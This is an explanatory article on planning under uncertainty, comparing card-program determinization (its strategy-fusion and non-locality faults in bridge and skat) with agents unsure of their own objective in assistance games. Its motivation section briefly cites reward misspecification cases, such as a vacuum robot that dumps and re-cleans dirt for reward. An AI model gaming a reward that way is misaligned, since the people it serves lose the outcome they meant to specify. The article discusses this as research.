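# Determinized search and agents that are uncertain of their own objective

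## How an agent can be unsure of its own objective, and how it can plan

Determinization is a method of planning when some relevant facts are hidden. A program guesses the hidden facts, solves the problem as if the guess were true, repeats this with many other guesses, and averages the results. Programs that play card games such as bridge and skat use this method because the other players' hands are hidden, and it has known faults in those games.

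The hidden fact can also be the agent's own objective. Some AI safety researchers propose building agents that start with a range of guesses about what their user wants and narrow it as they learn more. Such an agent can also use determinization, by working out the best plan for each possible objective and averaging the results. Nobody seems to have applied the card-game diagnosis to this case by name, so the comparison has to start from the definitions.

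### Planning when the objective is known

The usual model of step-by-step planning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given state and action
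- a reward function, which gives each state a number
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many authors attach rewards to actions as well as states, as does the example below.

A hypothetical kitchen robot has two steps to make dinner. At the first step it can beat eggs, which can only become an omelette, or fry onions, which it can turn into either soup or curry at the second step. The user wants soup, so soup earns a reward of 10 and curry earns 0. An omelette is acceptable and earns 7.

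A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, for example "fry onions, then make soup". The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, the soup policy has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the reward comes one step after the start. The omelette policy has a value of 6.3. The optimal value of a state is the highest value any policy can achieve from it, so the optimal value at the start of the evening is 9. The Q* of an action in a state is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Frying onions has a Q* of 9 and beating eggs 6.3, so the robot fries onions. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q* in every state follows an optimal policy.

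### Why a designer would leave the objective open

All of this assumes the reward function is given, but somebody has to write it. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, explained on the podcast TalkRL why this is difficult. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on rewards, treats the reward function as a specification of the best behavior in every circumstance that could arise, but no designer has thought through all of them.

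*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a textbook example from Russell and Norvig, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a subtler failure. An engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to recognize them and defines the reward in terms of its output. When the robot encounters lava, the classifier's output is meaningless, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

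Their remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. She tested it only in places without lava, where a reward function that penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore consider both about equally likely. The researchers do not expect this remedy to work well unless the reward functions the robot considers include a reasonable approximation of the true one.

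An agent that learns its objective by watching people can also be left uncertain of it. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behavior, and Ramachandran and Amir observe that behavior rarely carries enough information to identify a single reward function. In their four-state example, at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy. Their method therefore gives each candidate a probability. It assumes that the person is more likely to take an action the higher its Q* under the true reward, and it updates the probabilities with each observed action.

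Much of today's AI training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and that rewarding single responses discourages clarifying questions.

### The objective as a hidden fact

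Suppose now that the kitchen robot does not know which of the two dishes its user wants. It has two reward hypotheses, each written θ:

| Dish | Reward if the user wants soup | Reward if the user wants curry |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 10 | 0 |
| Curry | 0 | 10 |
| Omelette | 7 | 7 |

The robot's belief, written b, is the set of probabilities it currently gives to the hypotheses. Say it gives soup 0.6 and curry 0.4.

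The standard tool for hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, an MDP in which the agent does not see the whole state and relies on observations that give clues to it. Researchers fit an unknown objective into this form by making θ part of the state. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) does this for a robot arm that helps a person at a joystick grasp one of several objects. The state combines the arm's position and the person's goal. The system sees only the position, which every action can change, while the goal stays fixed. The joystick inputs are the observations.

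The agent updates its belief after each observation using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the kitchen robot sees its user put coconut milk on the counter, which the user would do with probability 0.6 if they wanted curry and 0.1 if they wanted soup. The products are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for curry and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for soup. After rescaling, the probability of curry is 0.8, up from 0.4.

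θ changes only what the result is worth and how the user behaves. It has no effect on the physics of the kitchen, so onions fry the same way whatever the user wants. The robot does not see its reward as it earns it, so it can learn about θ only from the user. If it did see its reward, serving one dish would be enough to determine θ.

### Assistance games

An assistance game puts that person into the model as a second player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to Fern and colleagues' 2014 work on "hidden-goal MDPs". The game has a set of states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that both players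 share, a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the robot know the probabilities behind the draw. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. This shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer does not have to add either as a separate aim.

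The parameter usually stays the same throughout. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the human's preference can change from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is set before play begins.

A two-player game is hard to solve, but it becomes a one-player problem if the modeler fixes the human's policy in advance. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. A fixed human policy gives the probability of each human action for each state and each θ, so the modeler can include those probabilities in the transitions and treat the human as part of the environment. The hidden part of the state is θ, and the human's actions are clues to it. The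 assistant's policy can depend on everything it has seen so far, but not on θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a different reduction, which finds the best pair of policies for the human and the robot together by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before the human learns θ. The resulting POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and parameter, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The set of actions is much larger, because the coordinator has to choose what the human would do under every possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that nobody can program a real person to follow the coordinator's plan. The fixed-policy version avoids that problem, but the assistant's policy is the best response only if the person behaves as the model predicts.

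*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) assumes an especially simple fixed policy, in which the human does nothing until a random moment and then reveals the entire reward function. In one example, the staff of an empty restaurant expect a range of customers. The first order reveals the objective, so until then it is sensible to prepare for many possible orders. The kitchen robot faces a small version of this problem if the user might name the dish while the robot is busy with the first step. Let q be the probability that this happens.

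### Four ways to plan with a belief

The robot thinks its objective is soup with probability 0.6 and curry with probability 0.4, and it has to choose between eggs and onions. It could follow at least four procedures to make this choice.

#### Average the rewards

The reward-averaging planner merges the hypotheses into one reward function, weighting each by its probability, and then solves an ordinary MDP. In the kitchen, the mean rewards are 6 for soup, 4 for curry and 7 for an omelette. The best plan that starts with onions ends in soup and is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The omelette is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the robot starts by beating eggs.

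Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the agent will learn nothing more about the reward, no policy has a higher expected value than the one this procedure finds. For any fixed policy, the chance of being in a given state at a given time does not depend on the reward function. The value of the policy is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, V(s, R) = w · R, in which the weights w come from the policy and the transition probabilities alone. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

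E[w · R] = w · E[R]

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the mean reward function, so the same policies maximize both sides. Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem more broadly, for many ways of combining an agent's shortfalls across different states, but their proof does not cover all of them. If the measure is Euclidean distance, for instance, a different policy can be best. The result about expected value is correct, and it is the one that matters for comparing planners.

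Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply it to a robot that makes office supplies after watching a person do so. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, an unknown value between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first all values of θ are equally likely, so the mean is ½ and the best choice is 50 of each. The person then makes two staples. Under the policy the robot assumes the person follows, this means that θ is below ⅓, so the mean drops to ⅙. Ninety staples are now worth 75 on average, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

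The condition about learning is essential. In Turner and colleagues' model, maximizing the mean reward is optimal in the limit as the expected wait for the human's message approaches infinity. When the message may come sooner, the agent must also account for the possibility of receiving it.

#### Average the optimal values

The determinized planner solves the problem separately under each hypothesis, as if that hypothesis were known to be true, and averages the resulting values of each action:

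Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q*(a; θ)

This robot takes the action with the highest average value, observes what happens, updates its belief and plans again. If there are too many hypotheses to list, it can average over a sample of them. Frying onions is worth 9 if the user wants soup, because soup follows, and also 9 if the user wants curry, because curry follows. The average is 9, compared with 6.3 for eggs, so the robot fries onions.

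Javdani and colleagues used this formula for their robot arm, minimizing costs instead of maximizing rewards. It is called QMDP or hindsight optimization. They describe it as estimating the future as if the robot will fully know the state at the next time step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) extend it to two players in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. For each possible goal, they compute the value that the human and robot could reach together if the robot knew the goal. The robot then averages those values over the belief it holds after seeing the human's latest action.

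Both of these first two planners "average over the hypotheses", and it is easy to take them for the same thing. They differ in the order of two operations. The reward-averaging planner averages first and then looks for the best policy, so a single policy has to serve every hypothesis. The determinized planner looks for the best policy first, once per hypothesis, and averages afterwards. In symbols:

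max over policies of Σ b(θ) V(θ) ≤ Σ b(θ) × (max over policies of V(θ))

The two sides are equal only if a single policy is optimal under every hypothesis with positive probability. No such policy exists in the kitchen example, so the two planners value frying onions differently, at 5.4 and 9. The difference disappears when only one decision is left. Once the onions are ready and the user has said nothing, both planners value soup at 6 and curry at 4, so both make soup.

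#### Sample one hypothesis and act on it

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, using the probabilities in its belief, and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. It does not average over the hypotheses. The kitchen robot draws soup six times in ten and curry four times in ten, and it starts with onions in both cases.

The version for MDPs is called posterior sampling. The agent draws a complete model, solves it, follows the solution for an episode, updates its belief with what it saw, and draws again. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) credits the idea to Strens. The agent in this literature is usually unsure of the transition probabilities too, and, unlike the kitchen robot, it observes the rewards it receives.

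Versions of Thompson sampling differ in how often the agent draws. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares a fresh draw at every time step with one draw per episode. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) explains that drawing often lets the agent use its latest belief, while drawing rarely lets it carry a single plan through to the end. For example, a kitchen robot that starts making soup and draws again after frying the onions could switch to making curry.

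#### Plan over beliefs

The Bayes-optimal planner treats the belief as part of the situation. For each action it considers what the agent might observe next, how each observation would change the belief, and what the best action would then be:

V(s, b) = max over a of { Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ E[V(s′, b′)] }

Here s′ and b′ are the next state and the next belief. In the kitchen, the value of frying onions depends on q. If the user speaks, the robot makes the right dish and earns 10. If not, it makes soup and earns 6 on average. Frying onions is therefore worth 0.9 × (10q + 6(1 − q)), or 5.4 + 3.6q, which exceeds the omelette's 6.3 when q is above ¼. The other two planners don't use q. The reward-averaging planner always values frying onions at 5.4, which is its value with a silent user (q = 0), and the determinized planner always values it at 9, which is its value with a user who always speaks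 in time (q = 1).

*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) distinguishes this solution from posterior sampling. The two were easy to confuse because posterior sampling was earlier called "Bayesian dynamic programming". Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation. Ordinary MDPs can be solved efficiently, but Turner and colleagues note that solving POMDPs in general is PSPACE-hard, and no efficient method is known for any PSPACE-hard problem. A large number of hypotheses makes planning harder still. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant that faces more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible building goals. Javdani and colleagues had only a few objects on a table to tell apart, but they still judged the full problem intractable and averaged the optimal values instead.

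## What goes wrong when card programs average over guessed deals

The determinized planner has a longer history in card games, where it is called perfect information Monte Carlo (PIMC). "Perfect information" means that every player can see every card, and "Monte Carlo" means random sampling. Researchers worked out the method's faults mainly by studying bridge.

Bridge has four players in two partnerships, with 13 cards each. They bid in an auction to set the contract, the number of tricks (rounds) that the winning side promises to take. One player on that side, the declarer, then plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table. The declarer sees these 26 cards, and the 26 hidden cards could be split between the two defenders in 10,400,600 ways. Skat is a German game for three players with a 32-card deck. Each player starts with ten cards, and the rest could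 be arranged in about 43 million ways, as Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) calculate in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*.

### How PIMC picks a card

A bridge deal with all the cards face up, which players call a double-dummy deal, is an ordinary search problem, much like chess. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001) credits Levy with proposing determinization for bridge card play in 1989. Ginsberg's program, also called GIB, appeared in 1998 and was the first strong bridge program to use it. Earlier programs tried to recognize standard situations and copy human techniques, with little success. In 1994 the champion Bob Hamman described them as worse than hopeless.

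When GIB has to play a card, it goes through these steps:

1. It samples deals that fit its own cards, the bidding and the play so far, usually about 50 of them.
2. For each legal card and each sampled deal, it plays the card and calculates the result if everyone could see all the cards and played perfectly from then on.
3. It adds up the results for each card, giving more weight to likelier deals.
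4. It plays the card with the highest total. At its next turn it samples new deals and starts again.

If s(m, d) is the result of playing card m in deal d, and w(d) is the weight of that deal, GIB picks the card with the highest

Σ w(d) s(m, d)

With weights that add up to 1, this is the determinized planner's formula, with deals in place of reward hypotheses.

The weights come from Bayes' rule. Suppose West, one of the defenders, had a chance to play the king of spades but played another card. GIB calculates that not playing the king would be a mistake in 80% of the deals where West has it. It therefore lowers the probability that West has the king and gives those deals less weight.

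All this was practical because GIB's solver needed only about a second for a full deal on the computers of the time. At the 1998 world championships, GIB entered a card-play contest against 34 of the best players in the world and finished twelfth. PIMC suits bridge partly because each card played reveals more of the deal, but even in bridge its calculations contain errors.

### Strategy fusion

Frank and Basin argued in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (preprint 1996, journal article 1998) that PIMC must fall short of the best possible play because of two separate problems, strategy fusion and non-locality.

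A card player often cannot tell several situations apart. These situations form an information set, and the player must make the same choice in all of them. PIMC solves each deal separately, so its solution can play one card in one deal and a different card in another, even when the player cannot tell which deal is real. Strategy fusion is the error of valuing a plan as if the player could make these different choices.

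Long and colleagues illustrate it with a small game tree. There are two possible worlds, which we can take to be equally likely, and the player does not know which is real. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Moving right leads to (c), which wins in both worlds. Moving left leads to a second choice, between (a) and (b), which the player must make without learning anything new.

| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | Average |
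|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then (a) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Left, then (b) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, to (c) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PIMC solves each world separately and finds that moving left wins in world 1 when followed by (a), and in world 2 when followed by (b). Moving left therefore averages 1, the same as moving right, so PIMC may choose it. But no plan that starts with left wins in both worlds, and the best such plan is worth 0.

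Long and colleagues point out that overestimating a move does not always lead to a mistake. It does so only when one part of the tree contains choices whose payoffs are reversed in different worlds, as with (a) and (b), and another part offers a move that is guaranteed to be better. If (c) lost in both worlds, PIMC would still overestimate the left move, but left would be the correct choice anyway. If (c) were instead worth slightly less than it is now, say 0.9 in both worlds, PIMC would no longer calculate a tie. It would always make the mistake of going left, giving up a guaranteed 0.9 for a gamble worth 0.

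Ginsberg describes the same mistake at the bridge table. Suppose the contract depends on the queen of spades, which either defender is equally likely to have, and the declarer has four ways to play:

| Line of play | If West has the queen | If East has the queen | PIMC's estimate | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assume West has it | succeeds | fails | 50% | 50% |
| B: assume East has it | fails | succeeds | 50% | 50% |
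| C: put off the guess | succeeds | succeeds | 100% | 50% |
| D: a line that works either way | succeeds | succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The entries for line C assume the cards are face up, so the declarer always guesses right. Line C's real chance of success is 50% if the declarer learns nothing useful before guessing. GIB's sampling method gives C and D the same score, so it chooses between them at random.

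The error can also lead a program to bid too high if it relies on PIMC's estimates during the auction. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) discusses a hand in which the declarer's side holds all the high spades except the queen. PIMC calculates that the declarer will always take all four spade tricks, but the real chance is about half.

On this hand, a good declarer would play other suits first to learn how many spades each defender is likely to hold, and then guess who has the queen. PIMC never chooses a card to gain information, because its calculations assume that the declarer will know where the queen is by the next decision. Ginsberg notes that it may still gain some by accident when it postpones a guess.

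Russell and Norvig criticized the method in their AI textbook under the name "averaging over clairvoyancy". Long and colleagues quote them as writing that in one simple example it suggests a course of action that "no sane person would follow". Smaill's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), give an example with two roads. Road A leads to a small heap of gold. Road B leads to a fork, where one branch leads to a mound of jewels and the other to being killed by a bus. A traveler who knows which branch has the jewels should take road B, whichever branch it is. Averaging over the two cases therefore recommends road B even to a traveler who does not know and has an even chance of being killed.

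### Non-locality

When all the cards are face up, the value of a position depends only on what can happen after it, so a program can calculate it by searching forward. When some cards are hidden, the value can also depend on branches of the game tree that play did not take, because an opponent who knows more than the player may have steered the game away from them. Frank and Basin called this dependence non-locality.

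In Long and colleagues' example, the opponent knows which of two worlds is real and the program does not. The opponent moves first:

- In world 1, the opponent can win immediately.
- In world 2, the same move would lose immediately, so the opponent moves left instead and gives the program a turn.

The program then has two moves, one that is right in world 1 and one that is right in world 2. The rules allow the opponent to move left in either world, so PIMC samples both worlds, finds that each move wins in one of them, and picks at random.

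But an opponent in world 1 would have taken the win, so the program only gets a turn in world 2 and can always work out the correct move. The evidence is in the branch the opponent turned down, which a search starting from the program's own turn doesn't include.

Cazenave and Ventos describe a related mistake by GIB in a contract to take 12 of the 13 tricks. A defender leads the ace of diamonds and then a low club. A human declarer can infer that this defender does not have the queen of clubs, since leading that suit would put the queen at risk. GIB does not make this inference and plays as if the defender has the queen.

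GIB's weights are meant to capture inferences of this kind. In the two-world example, a program with a correct model of the opponent would use Bayes' rule to give world 1 a probability of 0, and PIMC would then choose correctly. That model is hard to get because it would have to predict what each player would do with every hand they might hold. Ginsberg found it impractical to run GIB's own card-play routine on all those hypothetical decisions, so GIB uses rougher estimates.

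Better weights at the current turn also leave a problem with plans for later turns. Cazenave and Ventos show this with a tree of three equally likely worlds. An informed opponent chooses whether play goes to position d or position e, and the uninformed player moves next. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Player's move | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at d | 1 | 0 | 0 |
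| Right at d | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best move at e | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At d, moving right wins in two of the three worlds, so it looks best. But if the player plans to move right, the opponent can win in all three worlds by going to d in world 1 and to e in worlds 2 and 3. If the player plans to move left at d, the player wins in world 1 whatever the opponent does. The plan that looks worse at d therefore raises the player's chance of winning from 0 to ⅓.

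The best move at d depends on what would happen at e, even though play can never get from d to e. A program can overlook this dependence without any strategy fusion, since the search that picks the right-hand branch at d already makes the same move in all three worlds.

### Why more samples cure neither fault

Small samples cause some of PIMC's errors. Cazenave and Ventos describe a hand on which a careful human always takes every spade trick by guarding against one rare layout of the missing spades. A program that never samples that layout may not guard against it. If a layout has a probability of 1%, a random sample of 50 deals will miss it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A sample of 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time, so a larger sample solves this problem.

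Sampling more deals does not remove strategy fusion or non-locality. As the sample grows, PIMC's estimate for each card converges to the average result over all possible deals, assuming that everyone can see all the cards. The player cannot see them all, so the result they can achieve may be different.

Each of Long and colleagues' trees has only two worlds, so PIMC can examine every world and still make these errors. In the first tree, it treats a coin flip as a certain win. In the second, it gives half the weight to a world that the opponent's move has ruled out. Frank and Basin wrote their paper partly to counter what they called the "optimistic suggestion" that a statistically significant subset of the possible deals would be enough.

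Ginsberg's tests fit this account. He ran GIB on the 180 problems in Bridge Master, a commercial training program, and it solved 100. It solved another 16 when he gave it more time, raised the number of sampled deals from 50 to 100, and supplied explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads. The three changes seemed to help about equally, so the extra deals probably accounted for only five or six of the new solutions.

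Some of GIB's mistakes came from failing to gather information, but most came from failing to combine several chances of success, as line D does in the spade example. GIB solved 31 of the 36 problems at the easiest level, then 23 and 12 at the next two, where combining chances matters more often. It solved 21 at the fourth level, where problems more often depend on complicated positions near the end of the deal.

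### The best-defence model and a test on bridge problems

To measure how much PIMC loses, researchers need correct answers to compare it with, and full bridge is too large to solve. Frank and Basin studied a simpler version of the game, now known as the best-defence model, in which the defenders can see every card but the declarer cannot. Since only the declarer has to deal with hidden information, a program can work out which deals any plan the declarer might follow would win against perfect defense.

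According to Frank and Basin, expert bridge texts typically analyze hands in the same way. Ginsberg gives several reasons why the assumption is reasonable:

- The declaring side usually has more of the high cards, so each defender can predict the other's hand better than the declarer can.
- Defenders can signal to each other through the cards they play.
- In records of human play, defenders make fewer mistakes than declarers from the fourth trick on, judged by what would be best with all the cards face up.

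The best-defence model leaves out deception. Cazenave and Ventos describe a hand in which PIMC may throw away a king because it assumes that the opponent sees all the cards and will always capture the king with the ace. A real opponent might hold back the ace and let the king win. The best-defence model would not correct this error, because it also assumes that opponents see all the cards. It corrects only PIMC's assumption that the declarer sees them too.

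Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, compared Monte Carlo sampling with two methods of their own on small game trees and a large database of bridge problems. Vector minimaxing makes the declarer play the same card in all worlds the declarer cannot tell apart. Payoff-reduction minimaxing also tries to deal with non-locality. Monte Carlo sampling solved 66% of the bridge problems, while payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95% and was accurate enough to reveal five errors in the expert text that supplied the problems.

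Sampling thus failed on about a third of the problems, roughly seven times as many as the best alternative. This is good evidence that the faults can change which card a program plays, as well as its estimates. It doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary play, because authors choose textbook problems to test a particular skill, while in many ordinary deals the right play is obvious or the choice makes no difference.

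### What bridge and skat programs use now

PIMC is still in use, but some of the best programs have moved beyond its plain form. In *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games*, Edelkamp (2025) says it is still a state-of-the-art algorithm for games with hidden information. He reports that the best bridge and skat programs rely mainly on search rather than neural networks. Some use PIMC with extensive analysis of face-up deals, while others use methods such as αμ, which Cazenave and Ventos designed to repair both faults. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave have also extended PIMC to reduce strategy fusion.

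Bridge programs still rely heavily on solving deals with the cards face up. Stone, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2025) write in *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* that AI has made little progress in bridge in over 25 years, and that the search method Ginsberg published in 1996 for face-up deals still supports the best bidding and card play. They are now building databases of solved positions.

Kermit, the first skat program to reach expert level, used PIMC. According to *Inner-Learning* (Edelkamp, 2026), researchers later added neural networks to improve its guesses about the hidden cards. Edelkamp improves the guesses of a current skat engine, which still generates possible deals and passes them to a solver. His rules infer hidden cards from the other players' choices. For example, a defender who does not overtake a card with the ace or ten of trumps probably has neither. Correcting and extending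 these rules raised the engine's win rate from 84.65% to 85.84% over 83,844 games. Better guesses help with the kind of inference that the two-world non-locality example requires, but they do not stop a solver from treating each guessed deal as known.

Some bridge programs work differently. Nook, from the French company NukkAI, combines machine learning with logical rules. Brogan reports in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that Nook beat the records of eight world champions in 2022. Vanian (2022) explains in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* that Nook and the champions each played against computer opponents, not each other, and Nook scored higher. The website Bridge Base Online (BBO) also offers a robot called Ben, which learned from human play. BBO (2024) says Ben's card-play engine does not rely on double-dummy analysis. In BBO's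 comparison in *AI Evolution in the World of Bridge*, an advanced version of GIB outplayed Ben as declarer, and the two were about equal in defense.

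## Strategy fusion when the hidden fact is the agent's reward

The kitchen robot can make the same mistake as a bridge program. Suppose its user never says which dish they want (q = 0). The determinized planner still assigns frying onions a value of 9, as if the robot could then make whichever dish the user wants. But the robot gets no new information by frying the onions, so it has to make the same dish whichever one the user wants. Frying onions is therefore worth 5.4, while an omelette is worth 6.3, so the robot gets 0.9 less reward on average by frying onions.

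In card-game terms, the two cases form one information set, and the planner has assigned a value to a plan that makes different choices within that set. Strategy fusion can involve any hidden fact that matters to a later choice and is still unknown when the player makes it. An objective can meet both conditions, just as the location of a queen can. The kitchen example has the same structure as the two-world tree that Long and colleagues drew for card games. Soup and curry are the leaves with opposite payoffs, and the omelette is the move that pays off in both worlds.

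Strategy fusion does less harm in card games because play gradually reveals the deal, and a bridge declarer cannot put off a guess beyond the hand's 13 tricks. An agent uncertain of its objective may be able to put off its guess indefinitely, because the user may never reveal the objective and the agent may have no deadline.

### Three values in a fixed order

An agent with belief b can attach three different values to the same situation:

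- The mean-reward optimum is the most that any plan can earn on average if the agent ignores all further clues about θ. The reward-averaging planner calculates this value.
- The Bayes-optimal value is the most that any plan can earn on average if the agent uses the clues it will really receive.
- The average optimal value is what the agent would earn if it learned the true θ now, averaged over the hypotheses.

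They always come in the same order:

mean-reward optimum ≤ Bayes-optimal value ≤ average optimal value

The first inequality holds because an agent that receives clues can ignore them, so the Bayes-optimal planner can choose any plan available to the mean-reward planner. The second holds because, under each hypothesis, the best plan that uses clues earns no more than the optimal plan for that hypothesis alone, and so it also earns no more on average.

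The two outer values differ only in whether the planner averages or maximizes first, as with the reward-averaging and determinized planners compared earlier.

Hauskrecht, in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), proves a longer version of the ordering for POMDPs in general. The proof moves the maximization past one average after another, and each move raises the value or leaves it the same. In words, the calculations differ in what the agent's choices may depend on:

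| Calculation | What the next action may depend on |
|---|---|
| No observations | nothing |
| Exact | what the agent observes |
| QMDP | the true hidden state |
| MDP approximation | the true hidden state, which the current action may depend on too |

The first row is a little more restricted than the reward-averaging planner, which can see the kitchen and ignores only the clues about θ. The last row is the average optimal value.

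The gaps between the values measure what information is worth. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected increase in future reward from an action that gathers it, compared with the alternatives. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) prove in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* that an observation that carries no penalty never has a negative expected value, again because the agent can ignore it.

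The Bayes-optimal value exceeds the mean-reward optimum by the value of what the agent will actually learn, minus what it gives up to learn it. The average optimal value exceeds the Bayes-optimal value by the amount the agent loses because it must give something up to learn its true reward function, wait to learn it, or act without knowing it. A determinized planner leaves out this loss.

### QMDP and hindsight optimization

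The determinized planner has been used for decades in research on hidden states in general. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced it as QMDP in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, naming it after the Q-values of the underlying MDP, the version of the problem in which the agent sees everything. Since QMDP assumes that the agent will know the hidden state from the next step on, it assigns no value to reducing uncertainty. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that any reduction that does occur is incidental.

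This optimism does not extend to the current action, because the planner has to pick one action now and averages that action's results over all the hypotheses. It therefore values a final, irreversible choice correctly. The error arises only when another choice follows, so the planner tends to overvalue actions that postpone the decision.

In hindsight optimization, a closely related method, each sample fixes one whole possible future, including its random events. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) used it for problems in which the outcomes of actions are random. It has also been used for problems with random inputs from outside the agent's control, which *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) studies. That paper uses a term it calls "hindsight bias" to bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best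 one.

QMDP and hindsight optimization can give different values when a problem has random events as well as hidden facts. Suppose a delivery robot must decide whether to take a waterproof cover, and there is an even chance of rain. QMDP fixes the user's goal but still treats the rain as random. Hindsight optimization also fixes the weather, so it plans one trip with the cover for the rainy future and another without it for the dry one. Its estimate is at least as optimistic as QMDP's. *DESPOT* (2016) describes averaging the values of the fully observable problem, as QMDP does, as an approximate form of hindsight optimization that takes less computation.

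If the goal is the only unknown and the world responds predictably, the methods agree, because fixing the goal leaves nothing else uncertain. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues treat them as the same method for this reason in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017). Their robot minimizes costs, so the estimate is too low instead of too high.

An overestimate can still be useful as an upper bound, a number that the true value cannot exceed. Programs that look for near-optimal solutions to POMDPs need such a bound to show how much room for improvement remains. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) lists both the average optimal value and QMDP as upper bounds, with QMDP the tighter of the two. But an agent that chooses its actions by comparing such bounds can choose the wrong action, because the bound for one action may be much looser than the bound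 for another.

### An agent at a junction

A small example, which does not come from the literature, shows where this leads. An agent has one of two goals, A or B, and considers them equally likely. The discount factor is 0.95. At the start it can take a safe reward of 0.7, which ends the task, or move to a junction for no immediate reward. At the junction it has four options:

- leave by exit A, which pays 1 if the goal is A and 0 if it is B
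- leave by exit B, which pays 1 if the goal is B and 0 if it is A
- ask, which costs 0.05 and reveals the goal before the next step
- wait, which costs nothing and reveals nothing.

Either exit ends the task. The agent learns about its goal only by asking.

At the start, the determinized planner evaluates each move as if the goal were known. If the goal were A, the agent would move to the junction and leave by exit A, which is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and leaving by exit B would be worth the same if the goal were B. The average is 0.95, which is above the safe 0.7, so the agent moves to the junction.

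At the junction it plans again. The last column below gives the real value of each action, assuming that the agent makes the best possible choices afterwards:

| Action at the junction | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | Planner's average | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exit B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

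The planner values three of the four actions correctly, but it values waiting at 0.95 because it assumes that the agent will know the correct exit one step later. The best the agent could actually do after waiting is ask, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Because of this error, the planner ranks waiting first, and the agent waits.

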